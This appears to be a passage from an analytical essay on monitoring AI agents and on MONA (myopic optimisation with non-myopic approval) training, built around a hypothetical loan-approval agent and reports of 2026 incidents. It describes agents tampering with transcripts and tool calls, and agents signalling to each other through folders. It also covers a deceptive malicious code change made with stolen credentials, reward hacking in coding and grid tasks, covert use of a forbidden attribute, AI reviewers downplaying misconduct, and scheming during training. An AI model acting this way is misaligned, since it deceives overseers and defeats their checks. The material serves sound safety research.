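Every alteration the investigators found was a small, obvious test, and the agents didn't alter their written reasoning, so it still described what they were doing. The investigators couldn't rule out subtler alterations, because a successful one might leave no trace, but if there had been any, they would have expected to also find some moderately sophisticated attempts.

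This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, yet the transcripts it gave METR contained altered tool calls. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a separate record. But METR guesses that a model checking the agents' work would have read transcripts like the ones METR received. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

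A lender can reduce the risk by comparing the agent's log with one the agent can't access, such as the bank's record of payments. The agents' written reasoning served a similar purpose in July. If future models reveal less in their reasoning, investigators will have one fewer record to compare.

### Steps that look harmless one at a time

Even an accurate record can mislead a monitor that judges each action separately. In July, agents passed messages to one another by creating folders, and creating a folder is ordinary behaviour. OpenAI's expanded monitoring therefore covers sequences of activity as well as individual actions and reasoning.

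Suppose the lender's agent takes three steps with each bad loan. It lends more than the applicant asked for, records the income check as done by phone, and refinances the loan just before day 90. The first two steps each occur in 10% of honest loans, and the third occurs in 5%. If the steps are independent, all three occur in one honest loan in 2,000. An honest agent would produce that combination about once every ten days, while the harmful agent would produce it 20 times a day.

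However, a monitor that waited for the full sequence would bring back most of the delay, because the refinancing comes almost three months after the approval. The first two steps happen on the day of the approval. They occur together in about two loans a day when the agent is honest and 22 when it isn't, so a monitor that acts on those two steps alone could notice the change almost immediately.

The lender also has to sample whole loan histories rather than individual actions. If it reads a random 5% of actions, the chance that it reads all three steps of a particular loan is one in 8,000. Reading the complete histories of 5% of loans takes about the same effort and raises that chance to one in 20. Several agents could still divide the steps between them, as the July agents did when one found credentials and others used them, so the lender needs to include every agent's actions in each loan's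 history.

### More alarms than people can read

Large developers have to monitor far more activity than 200 loans a day. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that monitoring chains of thought offers little practical protection, because detecting misconduct in one run is different from raising useful alerts across millions.

Suppose a developer has a million runs a week, of which 100 involve serious misconduct, and its monitor catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the other runs. Staff would receive 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct. If each alarm took ten minutes to read, reading them all would take 42 people working full time.

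A second monitor could filter the alarms from the first. If it passed on 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones, staff would have about 580 alarms to read, 81 of them correct, which three people could manage. But the second monitor would have to make different mistakes from the first. If the same excuses misled both, the second would filter out the cases the developer most needed to see.

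METR's own investigation gives reason to worry about AI reviewers. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The AI reviewer that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reviewer to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. Both reviewers used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attacking agents. The investigators did not see any reviewer lie, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

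The other agents were not a substitute for reviewers either. Across all the transcripts, METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none of those agents did.

Küsters's objection still stands after OpenAI's replay, because the replay used runs already known to be bad and so gives little evidence of how many alarms staff would face in an ordinary week. But "little practical protection" may be an overstatement, because when many agents misbehave together, a monitor has many chances to catch one of them. If reviewers read 5% of 1,200 agents' runs and had an independent 20% chance of recognising the problem in each, they would almost certainly catch at least one. A serious attack by a single agent would be much harder to catch, as would misbehaviour disguised well enough to fool every reviewer.

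### Alarms that nobody acts on

Faster detection makes the response matter more. The lender's five-day response was a small part of the 105-day window under outcome monitoring. If the first catch comes after five days, the same response takes up half of the window, and half of the damage happens during it. If staff wrongly dismiss half of the correct alarms, they will take ten days on average to act on one, and if they dismiss nine out of ten, they will take 50 days. Staff may well get into the habit of dismissing alarms if they see almost as many false ones as correct ones.

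Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. It might also have missed or failed to act on an earlier alarm from a reasoning monitor. Unlike an alert about network traffic, though, that alarm could have shown what the agents were trying to do.

OpenAI is working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if the staff it pages don't respond quickly, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. Automatic stops would remove most of the response time, but an alarm as unreliable as the lender's would shut down an honest agent 73 times a year. The lender could instead automatically hold only the flagged loan and any others that fit the same pattern until somebody has checked them. The monitor would then have to read each loan before the money goes out, because the borrower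 may have spent it by the next morning.

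## Does rewarding approved steps remove the motive to deceive?

The lender could also use its reviewers' judgements to reward the agent, so that the agent learns to make better loans. A reviewer's mistakes then matter more, because training reinforces any trick the reviewer misses. If the reviewer only raised alarms, the lender would lose time when a trick was missed, but the agent would not be rewarded for it.

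*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compare feedback on each step of a mathematical solution with feedback on the final answer. The outcome delay in mathematics is almost zero, because a grader can check the answer as soon as the model finishes.

Later work from Google DeepMind found that scoring each step isn't enough, because ordinary reinforcement learning still passes later rewards back to earlier steps (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The agent therefore learns a process that looks good and also earns a high final reward, even if the reward comes from a trick nobody has noticed. The paper proposes an alternative called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

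### Cutting the link to later rewards

At step i of a task, ordinary training favours the action that maximises

r_i + E[r_(i+1) + r_(i+2) + … + r_T]

Here r_i is the reward for the current step, T is the last step, and E is an average over what might happen next. Developers often give later rewards less weight. The part in brackets gives the agent a reason to prepare, because an action that earns nothing today can still raise a reward next month. MONA removes that part and puts a forecast in its place:

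r_i + A_i

A_i is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the task's prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results.

Suppose the lender's overseer scores each new contract by forecasting the chance that the borrower will repay. The lender also gives the agent a reward of 1 on day 90 if the loan has no recorded default. One applicant has a 70% chance of repaying. The agent can add an unusual clause to this applicant's contract that lets it refinance the loan without asking staff. It can then refinance on day 89 so that no default appears. The overseer doesn't know what the clause is for and scores the contract slightly lower with it.

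| | Plain contract | Contract with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's forecast on the day of approval | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Average reward on day 90 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| What ordinary training maximises | 1.40 | 1.68 |
| What MONA maximises at approval | 0.70 | 0.68 |

MONA steers the agent toward the plain contract instead of the clause that ordinary training favours. This works even if the overseer never discovers the refinancing trick, as long as they see no reason to prefer the clause. The agent also receives its reward on the day of approval, so it doesn't make 18,000 loans before learning from the first.

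This protection covers what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the high reward. Refinancing an ordinary loan on day 89 could be a single-step hack if the lender treats the day-90 reward as the immediate reward for refinancing. To prevent this, the lender would have to drop the day-90 reward and have the overseer score the refinancing too.

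### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, with the same rewards for both. Two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model by current standards.

In the first experiment, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, and the program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent had learned to cheat. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. This agent scored lower in training but higher on tests the researchers had held back.

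In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, but it matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore nationality, so a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary.

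A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained agent scored higher, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either agent's summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinarily trained agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

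The ordinary agent had hidden applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $355 a year more than she spent. The agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when her application listed her as Welsh, but warned that her margin was extremely low when it listed her as English.

The penalty may not have caused this concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still hid it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a final reward can teach an agent to use forbidden information covertly better than it supports the claim that monitoring drives the agent to do so.

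The third setting was a small grid on which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game after the first box, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score with both. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from data that the original researchers released. The ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

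The researchers also used the grid to test intermediate versions, in which the agent's training took account of rewards a few steps ahead. Counting rewards from further ahead made cheating more common. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, training could count rewards from further ahead without the agent learning to cheat. A lender that wanted to count some later results would therefore need to know how long the shortest way of cheating takes, and it usually won't know that.

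### Where the forecasts come from

The near-perfect result on the grid relied on near-perfect approval, because the researchers solved the game in advance and used the solution to score every move. A lender has no such solution. If officers spent ten minutes forecasting each of 200 loans a day, the work would take 33 hours of staff time daily, so the lender would probably train a model to imitate their forecasts.

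Heath tried something similar on the grid, replacing the perfect scores with those of a simple trained model. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Its lack of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. Most of the tests were also single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and with more training the agent might have become competent or learned to cheat.

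The quality of the approval may also help explain why the MONA agent wrote good tests in the programming task. In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, the podcast host Filan (2025) pointed out that a rater who checked only correctness would give full marks to ten trivial tests. MONA would then give the agent no reason to write thorough ones. Lindner replied that the rating model probably also favoured thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that the team had not run a version without this bias. He considers the bias realistic, because a human reviewer would also find ten identical tests odd. Both training methods used the same rater, so the bias can't explain why only one agent learned to cheat.

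An overseer can also be wrong about the future. Filan raised the AI researcher Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that an overseer who misjudges an imagined outcome will reward a plan that ends badly, even if later rewards don't reinforce earlier steps. At the lender, officers might rate loans to one factory's workers highly because the factory has never closed. MONA would then teach the agent to make more of those loans.

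Only late outcomes can reveal such an error. MONA gives the agent immediate feedback, but the lender still waits 90 days to find out whether the feedback was right.

If the lender then retrained its overseer on the agent's own default records, it could restore the motive MONA was meant to remove. If refinancing hid the defaults on loans with the unusual clause, the retrained overseer would forecast that such loans do well and start rewarding the clause.

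Farquhar and colleagues found a version of this problem in their loan experiment. They had an unchanging copy of the model make each decision from the agent's summary, then scored the summary by the result. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy used nationality without anyone mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a prediction market, in which traders bet on the agent's eventual score, could fail the same way. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would forecast a high score, and the overseer would reward the summary without knowing why it was good.

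Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write in their blog post, also called *MONA*, that approval must not include step rewards worked out backwards from results. A lender could respect the spirit of this rule by checking its forecasts against loans that human officers made and managed, since the agent could not have altered those results. But the officers' loans may differ from the agent's, so forecasts that are good for one group might be poor for the other.

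### Persuading the overseer

A MONA agent can still gain from deceiving the overseer. If the overseer relies on the agent's credit memo, a false memo raises the forecast and earns the agent a higher reward the same day. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its immediate reward and approval, though not later states or rewards. They add that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer scores it can make single-step hacking more likely. The lender's overseer should therefore work from bank statements and payslips that the agent cannot edit.

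Byrnes's argument about penalties also applies here, because an overseer can penalise only the false memos it recognises. MONA mainly limits the reward an agent can gain from preparatory steps. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending malicious software and must get past a scanner. Under ordinary training, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because a successful attack brings profit later. With MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless the overseer thinks compression is useful in itself.

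One reader of Farquhar and colleagues' post asked whether training would produce actions that look good to the judges but accomplish nothing. Another commenter answered that an agent can more easily win a person's undeserved approval for the result of a weeks-long task than for a single step. That seems right for tricks that need preparation, but the lender's agent can falsify a memo in one step.

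Farquhar and colleagues expect single-step tricks to be easier to find and fix. In the programming experiment, some agents wrote programs that listed the expected answer to every test, and a penalty for long programs discouraged this. False memos would be harder to fix because they can be as short as honest ones.

### Work that doesn't divide into steps

A loan approval is easy to judge as a single step because an officer can examine the whole decision. A long negotiation is harder, because the value of an early concession depends on what follows. If developers score each message separately, the overseer may not be able to tell whether it helps, but if they score the whole negotiation as one step, the agent could carry out a complicated trick within it.

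Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm. The lender can't always follow this advice, because emailing the customer file takes only one action. Small steps also don't prevent gradual harm. The blog post concedes that the path to a serious multi-step hack might look best to people at every step. For example, replacing another loan officer might look sensible to the lender each month.

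MONA can also make an agent less capable. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later judged brilliant. An overseer would probably have scored the move low, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. The loan agent might also discover a reliable sign of repayment that no officer would recognise.

The agent can do more than copy people, however. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value an expert would achieve from the next state onwards, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If the approval is based on ideal forecasts, the agent does as well as any agent could. Both results assume that the forecasts are accurate, which the lender cannot check on the day it makes them.

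In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, preferring to monitor agents and correct the reward whenever someone noticed hacking. They wrote that this works only if developers can replace a faulty agent before it does high-stakes damage. The 2026 incidents were discovered slowly, which makes that condition harder to rely on.

### The case for rewarding results

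A developer could reward outcomes instead of approval. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should judge AI systems by outcomes wherever they can observe them. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, whereas an outcome "cannot be flattered". A borrower who can't pay will default however well the agent writes its memo. Rewarding outcomes would also let the loan agent learn the sign of repayment that no officer recognises.

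The argument is strongest when the result arrives before the agent can do anything else. Over 90 days, the agent may be able to change what the lender measures without changing whether the borrower can pay. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge a gap between an outcome and its measurement, and propose to narrow it partly by fixing the measure in advance. But a refinanced loan could still count as "no default by day 90", even if the lender set that definition before the agent made its first loan.

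The lender could close much of this gap by giving the agent no power over a loan after approval, but it would still have to wait for the reward. When outcomes can't be observed, Kazeev and Phan recommend measures that correlate with them, but the loan agent's padding showed how rewarding an early indicator can weaken that correlation.

An accurate result also doesn't guarantee an honest method. In the MONA loan experiment, the final reward correctly measured whether the decision matched the data, so the agent had no need to game it. The agent evaded the monitor because using nationality made its decisions more accurate.

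Kazeev and Phan accept that rewarding outcomes alone would teach AI systems to tell beneficial lies, such as exaggerating confidence in a treatment so that patients keep taking it. A loan agent could reduce defaults by falsely telling borrowers that one missed payment would cost them their homes. Kazeev and Phan therefore want honesty to be a constraint that no good result can outweigh. Enforcing that constraint requires someone to examine what the agent told people, so their proposal still needs some judgement of the process.

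Rewarding results can also reduce single-step deception, as Liang and colleagues showed with hindsight ratings, whereas MONA can't. Those ratings depended on product features that the chatbots could not change. In the MONA experiment with the unchanging copy, however, the agent's summary influenced the decision that set its reward. Hindsight is therefore safer when the agent can influence the result only by doing the task well.

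### Aims that training doesn't reach

Lindner agreed with Filan that the MONA paper is mostly about bad behaviour that training rewards, rather than aims a model already has. But one of its experiments shows that MONA can remove an existing habit. The experiment started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA taught it to do the task properly in about as many training steps as it took to train an agent from scratch. Because the agent kept cheating during this training, the lower reward for cheating could change its behaviour.

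A schemer that lends carefully during training would earn approval for every loan. Training would reinforce the careful lending without necessarily changing the agent's reason for it. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that an agent's goals may differ from its reward, and that it might choose a single action that commits its later selves to those goals. MONA doesn't reward such a plan, but a schemer may pursue it anyway. The lender would still have to limit the money and data the agent can reach, even if every step in training had earned honest approval.
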